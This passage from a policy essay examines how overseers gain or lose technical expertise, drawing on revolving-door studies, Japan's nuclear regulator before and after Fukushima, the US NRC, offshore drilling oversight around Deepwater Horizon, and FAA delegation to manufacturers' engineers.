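The external panel reviewed the new contract in November 1996 and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly classed this as acceptable. In 2003 a piece of foam broke open Columbia's wing. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) argues that the organisational causes were much the same as those of the Challenger accident. She had predicted another disaster in the last paragraph of her earlier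 book.

### Staff who move between overseer and industry

An overseer can also gain knowledge by hiring people who have worked in the industry. They bring tacit knowledge and know which records exist. But many will go back, and the hope of a job may affect what they do in the meantime. Economists predict two opposite effects. Staff may be strict to show future employers how skilled they are, or lenient to please them.

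In a 2015 study, the accounting researcher Ed deHaan and colleagues tested these predictions on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and compared the case results with where the lawyers went next. On the whole, the evidence favoured the first prediction, as lawyers who later joined private law firms tended to get tougher results while at the SEC. The researchers also found some signs of leniency in part of the sample.

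The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among US patent examiners in 2018. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, and much of this leniency extended to firms that could plausibly have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. As a result, later patents cited the patent office's grants less often, which suggests that the office was approving weaker inventions.

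The difference probably has much to do with what the next employer values. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants good litigators, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by winning a hard case. A firm that applies for patents benefits directly each time an examiner grants one. A safety inspector who hopes to work for an oil company or an airline is in some ways closer to the patent examiner, because the possible employer is the company being inspected.

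But a faulty valve may blow up the company's own platform, whereas a bad patent rarely hurts its holder. Operators therefore have some reason to value an inspector who finds faults, especially in parts of the system that could ruin them. Still, where there are only a few employers, as in nuclear power or among the developers that recruit from public AI institutes, an inspector who offends one may have few other places to work.

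Safety research also lacks the data that made these studies possible. Patent examiners make many comparable decisions, so a modest bias shows up in the statistics, but a nuclear inspector makes far fewer, and a wrong decision may have no visible effect for decades. Both studies compared decisions without measuring how much the staff had learned from industry or would have known without it, so neither shows whether the extra knowledge is worth the risk of bias.

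In an invented example with 100 defects, an inspector recruited from industry might find 60 and an outsider 30. If the recruit keeps quiet about half of the 60, the overseer learns of only 30, the same number the outsider would have found. The overseer gains from the recruit's experience only if it can prevent most of these omissions, for example by having a second inspector with no prospect of a job at the company check a sample of the recruit's work.

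## Nuclear regulators in Japan and the United States

If separation causes the expertise gap, a regulator that is part of an organization that promotes a technology should know a good deal about that technology. Japan had such a nuclear regulator until 2012, and the United States had one until January 1975. The Japanese regulator is easier to study because several inquiries examined it after the Fukushima accident.

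On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water flooded the switchboards and emergency generators, and the reactors lost their cooling. Nobody died from direct exposure to radiation, but 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which the government had created in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government investigation committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, reports that about 260 people worked on nuclear safety when NISA opened, up from about 140 before. About 100 of them were resident inspectors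 near the plants. It also reports that NISA recruited some specialists in mid-career, often engineers from companies that built nuclear equipment.

Most other officials belonged to the ministry as a whole and changed posts every two or three years, which the committee concluded made it difficult for them to develop specialised technical ability. The government rotated officials because its personnel policy warned that leaving one in the same post for a long time could cause harm. Frequent moves make it harder for officials to become friendly with an operator, but they also leave less time to learn to recognise when the operator is wrong.

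Being part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power widened NISA's expertise gap. NISA's staff rotated between posts under the ministry's personnel rules, which a separate agency with its own career staff could have avoided.

NISA's staff also spent much of their time reacting to accidents and scandals. Its leaders were responsible for industrial safety too, so they could also have to deal with problems such as a faulty gas water heater. A study group on using risk estimates in regulation began work in 2005, but stopped for nearly four years from November 2006 while NISA dealt with falsified inspection records and other misconduct at power companies. NISA officials often missed international meetings on safety standards, and staff from the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) sometimes went in their place. JNES was NISA's technical support organisation, a public expert body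 that does research and analysis for a regulator.

NISA also failed to get honest information from operators, even though it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Brookings Institution's *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary from soon after the accident, says that four major nuclear companies admitted in 2002 to hiding evidence of cracks from NISA. In 2007, seven of Japan's 12 utilities admitted to having falsified safety records.

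### The 15.7-metre wave

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could cause a large tsunami anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where no such event was on record. Seismologists disagreed about the warning, and TEPCO kept using a method that assumed no such earthquake would happen there. In 2006 the government revised its guide to earthquake-resistant design, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it, including for very unlikely tsunamis.

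The journalist Toshihiro Okuyama used court records in *TEPCO and its governance* to reconstruct what happened next inside the company. In spring 2008 a contractor calculated from the 2002 warning that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, which was only 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers began to study plans for a breakwater and a sea wall.

The engineers' managers at TEPCO did not believe the new tsunami height was a sound basis for design. One of them, Masao Yoshida, later told the government's investigators, "Academics can say it's possible as much as they like." On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask Japan's civil engineering society for more research and to keep the old tsunami height in the meantime. The engineers' group manager saw this as "buying time". A year later TEPCO also turned down the engineers' proposal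 for a team from several departments to work on the problem.

NISA was giving priority to shaking over tsunamis because an earthquake had hit another TEPCO plant in 2007. The interim reports from its plant checks covered ground motion and the strength of buildings. Tsunamis were to be covered in the final reports, but the accident happened before those were finished.

NISA's difficulty was partly that it lacked the 15.7-metre result, which came from TEPCO's own study. But that study drew on a public warning from another part of the government. NISA could have commissioned the same calculation if it had had people with the skill to see why it mattered and the time to pursue it.

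Seismologists generally did not expect a magnitude 9 earthquake there either, or the combination of two types of tsunami that they had studied separately. This doesn't excuse the lack of protection, because the engineers had calculated that a smaller earthquake could produce a wave far above the site. A wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready by March 2011, or high enough. The people who best understood the danger worked for the operator, but their managers overruled them.

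### Severe accidents

Japan's rules before 2011 did not cover what operators should do in a severe accident, in which the reactor core melts. Operators made their own plans and NISA reviewed them. According to the Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a think tank's follow-up to an earlier private inquiry, NISA asked for the probability of core damage from causes such as equipment failure and human error, and approved the plan if that probability was below a certain value. By 2004 the assessments covered all 52 existing reactors.

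The calculations left out earthquakes and tsunamis because the data were too uncertain, so operators and regulators had a reassuring number that excluded some of the largest dangers. The think tank believes this omission strengthened the "safety myth" that a plant which met the rules could not have a serious accident.

TEPCO had separately estimated the chance of a tsunami above Fukushima Daiichi's design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk was not high. In 2013 Japan's new regulator set a target of less than one large release of radioactive caesium per million reactor-years. If a wave above the design height would usually cause such a release, TEPCO had accepted a risk about 100 times the later target.

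An inspector could have challenged TEPCO's conclusion without settling the seismologists' dispute, by asking what would happen to the generators if the water reached them. Collins asked the same kind of question about the gravitational-wave detectors. Asking it at a nuclear plant requires a general understanding of how the plant works and the confidence to insist on an answer.

### Capture or lack of skill

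Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry, known as NAIIC, which put more emphasis on regulatory capture. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, used *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* to blame a bureaucracy that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and whose officials put their organisation's interests ahead of public safety. NAIIC found that regulators and operators both had an interest in avoiding lawsuits that might shut down plants. Both therefore had reason to resist new rules, which could suggest that the old ones had been unsafe.

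Kurokawa also called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, Nobuo Ikeda agrees that the industry had captured the government but rejects the cultural explanation. He points out that the nuclear industry lobbies much harder in the United States, and that if the fault lay in the Japanese character, nuclear plants elsewhere would be safe.

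The Brookings commentary distinguishes three kinds of regulatory failure: a lack of resources, mismanagement with poor technical expertise, and capture. It finds no evidence that NISA lacked resources. It faults NISA for outdated methods of assessing risk, but concludes that capture had, to a significant extent, turned the agency into a caretaker of the industry. For example, officials could hope for industry jobs after they retired, and one director general of the ministry had joined TEPCO.

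Staffing figures that the investigators published later cast doubt on the claim about resources. NISA began with about 260 people working on nuclear safety, or roughly five for each of the 52 reactors Japan had in 2004. The NRC, its US counterpart, had about 4,000 staff in 2010, or 38 for each of its 104 reactors. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because JNES and a separate safety commission supported NISA, while the NRC also regulates radioactive material in medicine and industry. Even so, the government's committee said NISA had too few people to work on problems beyond the latest accident.

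In *Lessons From Fukushima*, Lukner and Sakaki (2013) compared the government's inquiry with those by parliament, a private group and TEPCO. The organisers had distrusted one another's inquiries from the start, but Lukner and Sakaki found that the reports broadly agreed that oversight had been weak. One difference was that the government's committee thought NISA was independent in practice because the Nuclear Safety Commission, a body outside the ministry, checked its work. But NISA also waited for that commission to write the technical guides, and revising the earthquake guide took more than five years.

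NISA had the 2002 warning from a source with no stake in TEPCO, so its failure to press the company is better evidence of capture than leniency alone would be. But it isn't conclusive, because a government disaster-planning panel with no reactors to defend met 17 times between 2003 and 2006 and also left out this type of earthquake.

Capture and lack of skill probably reinforced each other. When the government convened a panel to revise nuclear standards in 2005, 11 of its 19 members came from the nuclear industry. A regulator with few experts of its own has to find them outside, and if it is captured, it has little reason to look beyond the industry. Both problems arose before Japan separated its regulator from the ministry, so separation cannot have caused them.

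### Japan after the separation

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA in 2012, can make its own rules, and its supporting agency is attached to the environment ministry. Staff who transfer to it from the ministries that promote nuclear power are not allowed to return. The rule removes the temptation to please a future boss there and gives officials a reason to build a career in safety.

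In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, so the experts who had advised NISA from outside now worked for the regulator. Separation in Japan therefore came with more in-house expertise. The Asia Pacific Initiative also saw signs that staff expertise was improving, though it did not measure their skill, so this evidence is encouraging but fairly weak.

The NRA also has stronger powers. Before the accident, the government largely left it to operators to bring old plants up to new standards. The NRA can now order a plant to close if it does not meet the latest standards.

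The Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank, was less impressed by the NRA's day-to-day work. It contrasts "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and counts a plant that completes them as safe, with regulation that sets a goal and lets the operator decide how to reach it. Inspectors need less skill to check that tasks are complete than to judge whether an operator's approach meets a goal. International reviewers also criticised the NRA for concentrating on minor specifications and on what inspectors could easily see.

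About 30 years before the ten-year investigation, Japanese operators began regular voluntary reviews of their plants against the latest knowledge. After misconduct at one plant, inspectors started to check the reviews. They looked for concrete results they could verify, so the reviews became a routine exercise with little attention to design weaknesses. Operators now have to carry out a broader safety evaluation and publish it.

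In 2020, these evaluations still covered earthquakes and tsunamis separately but left out the two together, fires and floods inside a plant, and accidents at several reactors at once. Operators were waiting for better methods, and the NRA's guidance let them extend the analysis step by step. Although the regulator was now independent, it had not yet required operators to estimate some of the dangers that Fukushima had revealed.

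The second premise has some support in the NRA's relations with operators. To show its independence, the NRA publishes minutes and sometimes videos of its meetings with them. Some operators fear saying something wrong in public or arguing with the body that decides whether their plants may restart. If operators are guarded in these meetings, NRA staff could find it harder to acquire interactional expertise.

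But the Asia Pacific Initiative found that before the accident, regulators and operators had not seriously discussed how much uncertainty to tolerate either. It attributed this partly to the operators' lack of the technical expertise needed to discuss safety in terms of risk. Japan also lacked good data on how often equipment fails. The NRA could not have gotten this expertise from the operators, however close it was to them.

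NAIIC recommended adding another overseer, a permanent committee of independent experts on nuclear power appointed by parliament. Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked on the inquiry, said one purpose was for people as expert as the administration to monitor it. Parliament created committees on nuclear power in 2013, but the think tank found that they lacked the specialist knowledge to do this.

### What the NRC inherited and built

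The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began separating its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961. The 1974 law that abolished the AEC moved its licensing and regulatory work, and the people who did it, to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The national laboratories went to the new energy research agency. To preserve the NRC's access to the laboratories, the law gave the NRC a research office and required other federal agencies to provide research services at the NRC's expense. The NRC could therefore buy expertise from laboratories that the companies it regulated did not own.

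The NRC still had gaps in its expertise when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The NRC's *Task V.F Organization and Management* lists the improvements planned afterwards, which included reorganising its inspection office and using technical consultants in subjects where staff needed help. The NRC also created an office to analyse data from operating reactors, and the industry set up its own body, INPO, to do much the same.

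Risk assessments of US nuclear plants have included earthquakes and other external events since the 1980s, and US rules require companies to collect data on equipment failures. Japan's regulator, which for most of this period belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, made less progress in assessing risk than its independent US counterpart. Other differences between the countries may explain some of this gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that independence prevents a regulator from acquiring technical skill.

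The NRC did not always use the skill it had, a problem that more training would not have solved. Brookings judged the NRC better than NISA at adopting new techniques but weak at enforcement. The NRC's inspector general had found 24 cases in which plants failed to report equipment defects, and the agency had imposed no penalties for such failures in eight years. In a 2002 survey, nearly half of the NRC's employees said that raising safety concerns might harm their careers.

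### Staff losses and reforms in 2025 and 2026

The NRC had fewer than 3,000 staff by the mid-2020s. In 2024 Congress made it easier for the agency to recruit and pay people with scarce skills. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for staff cuts as part of a reorganisation, although it allowed some teams, such as those licensing new reactors, to grow. The order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Hundreds of employees left during 2025.

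The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended special pay rates and more routes into senior technical posts to keep the NRC's best people. The group supports new reactor designs, whose developers have their own reasons to want expert reviewers. A reviewer who does not understand a design may ask for unnecessary information or miss a fault that later shuts down every reactor of that design.

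It is too early to know how much the losses have harmed the quality of reviews. An early sign of harm would be the NRC running fewer of its own calculations and accepting more calculations from applicants. Tighter deadlines make this more tempting, particularly for new designs, which few people outside the developer have studied.

These losses came half a century after the NRC became independent and followed decisions about its staff and priorities. A government could dismiss experts from a combined agency just as easily. But the losses do show that a separate regulator's expertise needs continuing political support, which is evidence against the view that money can close the gap permanently.

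### Devanney's defence of combined agencies

The engineer Jack Devanney thinks the United States, France and Japan "had it right the first time". He argues that under the AEC, American companies built plants that produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. In France, the regulator was part of the industry ministry, and the state utility effectively set its own safety standards. The utility also harmed no member of the public, he says, and France had almost completely decarbonised its electricity before the regulator became fully independent in 2006. Japan built about 60 reactors in an average of less than four years each.

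His argument is about incentives. A regulator responsible only for safety gets no credit for cheap power and does not have to count the harm from coal, so it will ask for too much safety however much it knows. He would prefer a market in which companies pay compensation for harm, but if a public body must decide, he wants it to be responsible for both power and safety.

George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, thinks Japan's new rules are so strict partly because the NRA had to prove its independence to a hostile public. He wants the NRA to use risk estimates more.

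The safety records, however, are weaker evidence than Devanney suggests. Suppose a lax regulator oversees 50 reactors for ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. That risk is 100 times the NRA's target for large releases, but there would still be about a 95 per cent chance of no serious accident in the decade. The American plants he praises also spent most of their working lives under the NRC, so the separate regulator deserves much of the credit for their record.

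France is his best case because the combined system lasted longer there and oversaw many more reactors. But the French regulator could also call on public nuclear experts in a body later called IRSN, so the French record does not show that a ministry can do without outside expertise.

Japan is his worst case. He does not claim that its reactors harmed nobody, and NISA was still the regulator when the tsunami struck. By March 2020, Fukushima Prefecture had counted 2,301 deaths related to the earthquake and the evacuation, not including people killed directly by the disaster. Ikeda may be right that an excessive evacuation caused much of the suffering, but the evacuation would not have been necessary if the reactors had kept their cooling.

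A regulator can also consider costs without promoting the industry. The NRC has to weigh costs against benefits before it requires many safety improvements at existing plants, and the 2025 order also directed it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. Japan's separation of regulation from promotion has not stopped nuclear power altogether. By 2020 the NRA had allowed nine reactors to restart and had approved six more, though some of the nine had since shut down again.

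An agency that balances electricity generation against safety must also know roughly how large the risk is. To compare the cost of a sea wall at Fukushima with the damage it might prevent, NISA would have had to make its own estimate of the tsunami risk or closely question TEPCO's.

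## Offshore drilling regulators before and after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) both leased out the seabed and inspected rigs, so it combined promotion and oversight, as Japan's NISA did. The Institute for Environmental Diplomacy and Security (2021) put the MMS offshore programme at about 900 staff, mainly engineers, environmental scientists, geologists and inspectors.

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department reviewed the work of its Minerals Management Service (MMS). Investigators interviewed more than 140 employees and sent surveys to nearly 400. The review produced two reports, the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) and the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010).

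### Inspectors and permit engineers

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had 61 inspectors. In the Gulf of Mexico, 55 of them covered about 3,000 production facilities, while on the Pacific coast five inspectors covered 23. A consultant had told the agency in 2007 that its staff had shrunk by 36 per cent since 1983, while oil production had grown by 185 per cent.

The number of drilling rigs in the Gulf fell from about 200 to about 100 in the decade before the accident. Over roughly the same period, the share working in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 19 to 37 per cent. The number of deepwater rigs therefore barely changed, at just under 40, so it doesn't explain why inspectors fell behind. But the equipment on those rigs was becoming more complex. William Reilly, co-chairman of the National Commission, told a hearing that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater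 technology (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010).

New inspectors learned by accompanying experienced ones. They began working alone after two months to two and a half years, depending on the office, without an exam. Only 39 per cent of the inspectors who answered the survey thought they had enough training. Some relied on company staff to explain the equipment on a platform, and some complained that industry-run courses taught how operators "want it, instead of how it should be."

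The Interior Department already had a better training programme for inspectors at its Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land. The programme combined classroom teaching, practical work and an exam, and could take more than a year. One offshore inspector who took it in 2008 "learned more in that 1 year than in 9 years with MMS."

Because MMS had no such programme, it tended to recruit from the industry. Many inspectors in the Gulf also had relatives who worked in the industry. One inspector arrived at a platform to find that the company had flown in his brother as its compliance officer. The inspector refused to work with him, and the company provided somebody else.

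Inspectors also depended on operators for much of what they saw:

- **Notice.** Fewer than 3 per cent of inspections in the Gulf in fiscal year 2009 were unannounced, compared with 92 per cent in the Pacific. Some operators stopped work while an inspector was on board.
- **Records.** Inspectors spent much of a visit checking the operator's own test reports, of which there could be 34. An inspector working alone sometimes needed a company representative to observe part of a safety test.
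- **Self-inspection.** From 2008 two district offices visited low-risk facilities only every other year. MMS meant to rely on the operators' own inspections in between, but did not require operators to submit them.

The engineers who reviewed permits had too little time. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, largely because of hurricanes. One engineer had a backlog of about 400 applications and was too busy to attend training. Engineers on night duty could not open the permit database from home, so they sometimes made decisions over the phone without a technical drawing. When one district refused a request, some operators called another. The Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, but found that engineers had waived safety rules without proper justification.

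### Standards written by the industry

MMS also relied on the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, for technical judgement. API committees write standards for equipment and procedures, and regulators can make those standards binding by citing them in their rules. This gives a small agency access to knowledge it could not develop on its own. But the committees' members have to follow the standards they write, which gives them a reason not to demand much more than most companies already do.

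API was also the industry's main lobbyist. The National Commission concluded that this compromised API's ability to set safety standards, and that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" rather than best practice. Because Interior had relied on API in writing its own rules, the regulations had the same weaknesses.

The investigators had few standards other than the industry's own for judging the regulator's decisions. When the Office of Inspector General checked whether Minerals Management Service (MMS) engineers had been right to waive a federal rule, it accepted agreement with an American Petroleum Institute (API) standard as one good justification.

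A regulator that relies on industry standards may also have nothing to enforce where the industry hasn't written any. At BP's Macondo well, the last major check before the blowout was a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for leaks. No federal rule or written industry standard required the test or covered how to interpret it.

### The cement plug at Macondo

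On 16 April 2010, four days before the blowout, MMS approved BP's plan for temporarily abandoning the well, which meant sealing it until the company was ready to produce oil. The rules required a plug near the top of the well, no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed, but BP proposed putting it about 3,000 feet below. According to BSEE's *APD Departures at the Macondo Well*, BP wanted to avoid damaging the place where it would later fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the well's inner pipe in position. BP offered a longer plug to compensate for the extra depth.

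The National Commission found that the MMS engineer approved the change to the plug's location in less than 90 minutes. He had spoken to BP and was convinced that the sleeve needed the space. That was a reasonable basis for deciding where the plug should go, but what the crew would do before setting it was more dangerous.

Heavy drilling mud holds back the oil and gas in a well. BP planned to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet before setting the plug. Macondo's mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon, against 8.6 for seawater, so this would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 pounds per square inch. With a plug of the same length at the greatest depth the rule allowed, the reduction would have been about 1,800. The exception BP requested therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the reduction. Most of it came from removing the mud before adding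 a second barrier, and the rule on plug depth did not address that.

The plan was safe only if the cement at the bottom of the well held. To judge that, the MMS engineer would have needed to know several things, as the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) shows:

- **Whether the cement was sound.** Some of the tests run by Halliburton, the cement contractor, had shown that the mixture was unstable. BP had one set of poor results from February but had not properly examined it. Halliburton pumped the cement before giving BP the results of its April tests.
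- **Whether the crew could detect a leak.** BP had not trained its managers on the rig to interpret a negative pressure test. The test clearly showed that oil and gas were entering the well, but they accepted an implausible explanation from the drilling contractor's crew.
- **What the crew would actually do.** The procedure that MMS approved on 16 April was not the last. BSEE's *Negative Test Protocols* includes a later version that a BP engineer emailed on 18 April and instructions from 20 April, the day of the blowout.

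The chief counsel concluded that regulators lacked the training or experience to evaluate the project's overall risk. Even without the cement results, an engineer with a good grasp of well control could have asked why BP was removing the mud before it had a second barrier.

BP had more knowledge than MMS but did not bring it together. Its Macondo team consulted BP's in-house cement expert on other matters, but nobody seems to have shown him the test data. BP also paid for live readings from the rig and had a room in Houston for monitoring them, but no policy required anyone to do so. The Safety Oversight Board later suggested that the regulator look into getting live rig data itself.

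MMS had also agreed to less frequent tests of Macondo's blind shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The rules required a test every 7 days, but in May 2009 MMS allowed up to 14 days when drill pipe was in the way. The Office of Inspector General found several exceptions of this kind. It could not tell whether they were necessary or merely convenient, because operators had often left out the required justification. MMS could have demanded the missing justifications without hiring experts. The Macondo exception probably did not cause the 11 deaths, since the chief counsel's team thought the crew had activated the preventer too late to stop the explosion.

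### BSEE after the split

In October 2011 the Interior Department divided MMS's former offshore programme between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Petroleum News reported that Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, had hoped to add hundreds of inspectors to the 60 or so in the Gulf and had pledged $29 million for inspection and other improvements.

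*Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described the reorganisation as complete but found that Interior still had difficulty carrying out its new requirements. In 2014 GAO surveyed offices in BOEM, BSEE and the Bureau of Land Management. Most reported continuing trouble filling vacancies, especially for petroleum engineers and geologists, and many were losing staff to industry. Interior officials blamed low pay and slow hiring. The reforms had not split the Bureau of Land Management, so its inclusion suggests that the offshore reorganisation was not the main cause of the staffing problems.

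Interior began paying special salary rates in fiscal year 2012. BOEM, for example, offered geologists, geophysicists and petroleum engineers 25 per cent above the basic government rate, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Officials at the Bureau of Land Management told GAO in 2015 that higher pay had been "somewhat effective" and had particularly helped with inspectors. But in 2016 GAO found that Interior had not evaluated whether its efforts to hire and keep staff were working.

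Training was slow to change as well. In 2010 both Interior reviews recommended certifying offshore inspectors. Six years later, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps*, GAO was still asking Interior to evaluate whether BSEE needed a certification programme. GAO also wanted Interior to define the technical skills that its key oil and gas staff should have. Without such a definition, it is hard to say whether BSEE had become more expert than MMS.

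GAO's Frank Rusco said BSEE had made much progress on safety and enforcement, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. He gave more credit to regional employees than to the bureau's leaders, who had started several management initiatives since 2013 and successfully implemented none. BSEE later commissioned the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021), whose committee thought the bureau wanted to look at safety across whole systems, which would take more skill than working through a checklist.

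BSEE continued to rely on industry standards. The 2010 rule requiring companies to adopt safety management systems was based on an API document, and the 2016 well control rule incorporated API's standard for blowout preventers. Making a standard compulsory gives the regulator more power over companies that ignore it, but the regulator still needs its own experts to identify what the standard leaves out.

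The bureau carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, according to the Interior Department, which oversaw nearly 1,300 structures that year. In 2009 MMS carried out about 3,300 production inspections and 561 drilling inspections in the Gulf, which then had more than twice as many structures. The 2009 figures leave out pipeline checks and other kinds of inspection, so the real increase is probably smaller than it looks. The counts also don't measure what inspectors understood, and MMS inspectors had complained that managers cared more about the number of inspections than their quality.

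GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) reports that BSEE's checks on companies' readiness for oil spills had fallen since 2019, partly because the agency had fewer staff. BSEE had met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Its rules for spill plans dated from 1997, and an update that drew on the lessons of Deepwater Horizon had stalled within the Interior Department.

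### The merged agency in 2026

The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would recombine BOEM and BSEE, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum did so by order on 10 July. The department gave the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on improvements to safety and inspection. BOEM and BSEE staff can keep their existing powers until the director reassigns their duties. By November the merged agency had completed its first sale of a seabed mining lease, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

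The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent. Burgum told a hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and pointed to savings from centralising communications, computing and personnel work. Both statements appear in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article posted by the office of Rep. Jared Huffman, who opposes the merger and has asked GAO to investigate it. Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thinks a merged agency could still focus on safety if Interior designs it properly.

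The career structure for inspectors has changed little. BSEE's *Inspector (Offshore Well Operations and Safety)* (2026), a job advertisement from June, offered $58,193 to $92,541 a year, with promotion no higher than GS-11, the same ceiling that the Safety Oversight Board reported for ordinary inspectors in 2010. BSEE's *Inspector (Well Operations)* (2026) offered more, $103,225 to $134,195, but for a senior post that included training other inspectors.

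MMS's experience gives little support to Burgum's plausible argument that one agency can share specialists more easily. In 2010 the agency's Pacific office had no specialist in digital mapping. It asked headquarters and the Gulf office for help, but neither had anyone to spare. A geophysicist and a biologist did the mapping work in addition to their regular duties.

### Budgets, technology and separation

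Much of the gap in the Gulf came from budgets and management. The Pacific office belonged to the same agency and enforced the same federal rules, but it had roughly ten times as many inspectors per facility and carried out far more surprise inspections. MMS could have sent more inspectors on Interior's existing certification course, but its managers had left inspectors off their list of essential staff and considered the job easy to fill.

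Pay mattered more for petroleum engineers, whom oil companies were competing to hire. Even in the better-staffed Pacific office, eight of the ten people who handled permits were close to retirement, and higher industry salaries made them hard to replace. Special pay rates can narrow the salary gap, but a government has to keep raising them as industry salaries rise.

Technical change made existing skills and rules less useful. The inspection form for drilling rigs had no place to record tests of safety devices, so inspectors wrote the results under "Remarks". But deepwater drilling had also advanced faster than the safety practices of BP and its contractors, even though these companies had far more money than the Minerals Management Service (MMS). When a regulator lacks expertise in a new technology, the operator may lack it too.

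MMS was split into BOEM and BSEE after investigators found the expertise gap in 2010, so the split did not cause it. The split may have created some difficulties afterwards by putting BOEM's geologists and BSEE's drilling engineers in different bureaus, but GAO did not attribute the shortage of specialists to it in any of its reviews from 2012 to 2016. The split also did not bring expertise by itself. The public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan disputes the common view that mixed missions made MMS fail. If he is right, dividing the missions could not have been enough to fix the agency.

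European experience also suggests that separation need not make offshore work more dangerous. The legal scholar Weaver notes that from 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The National Commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department in 1991, and it required operators to write a safety case, a structured argument that an installation was safe enough. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of separation, but the United States was the one with a combined agency in those years.

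## Aviation certification and delegation to manufacturers' employees

MMS let the oil industry write many of its standards, but MMS engineers decided whether to approve a well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and authorises aircraft manufacturers' employees to make many of its decisions. This practice, called delegation, is the clearest case of an overseer relying on an operator's judgement as well as its data.

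A new airliner needs two main approvals. A type certificate approves the design before any aircraft of that type carries passengers. An airworthiness certificate then confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The type certificate takes much more judgement, because the FAA has to predict how the design will behave over decades of flying.

Congress first authorised the use of outside designees in the 1920s. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the system worked for design engineers. A designee usually had 15 to 20 years' experience and worked for the manufacturer, often on the aircraft under review. The manufacturer usually nominated and paid the designee, while the FAA appointed the designee and supervised the work. In principle, designees did the routine checking, and the FAA set the rules, designed the tests and made the final decision.

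In practice, designees took over much more. Between 1980 and 1992, their number in the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 per cent, while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31 per cent. The ratio of designees to staff rose from about 3:1 to 11:1, and passed 30:1 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. In 1993, Congress's auditors concluded that the FAA was delegating 90 to 95 per cent of its regulatory activities.

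### The argument from the bird-strike test

Downer thinks the FAA delegates because it has to, and he uses one of its simpler tests to make his case. To find out whether an engine can survive swallowing birds, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Because engines are expensive, the FAA tries to get the most from each test by recreating the worst possible collision, and somebody has to decide which collision that is.

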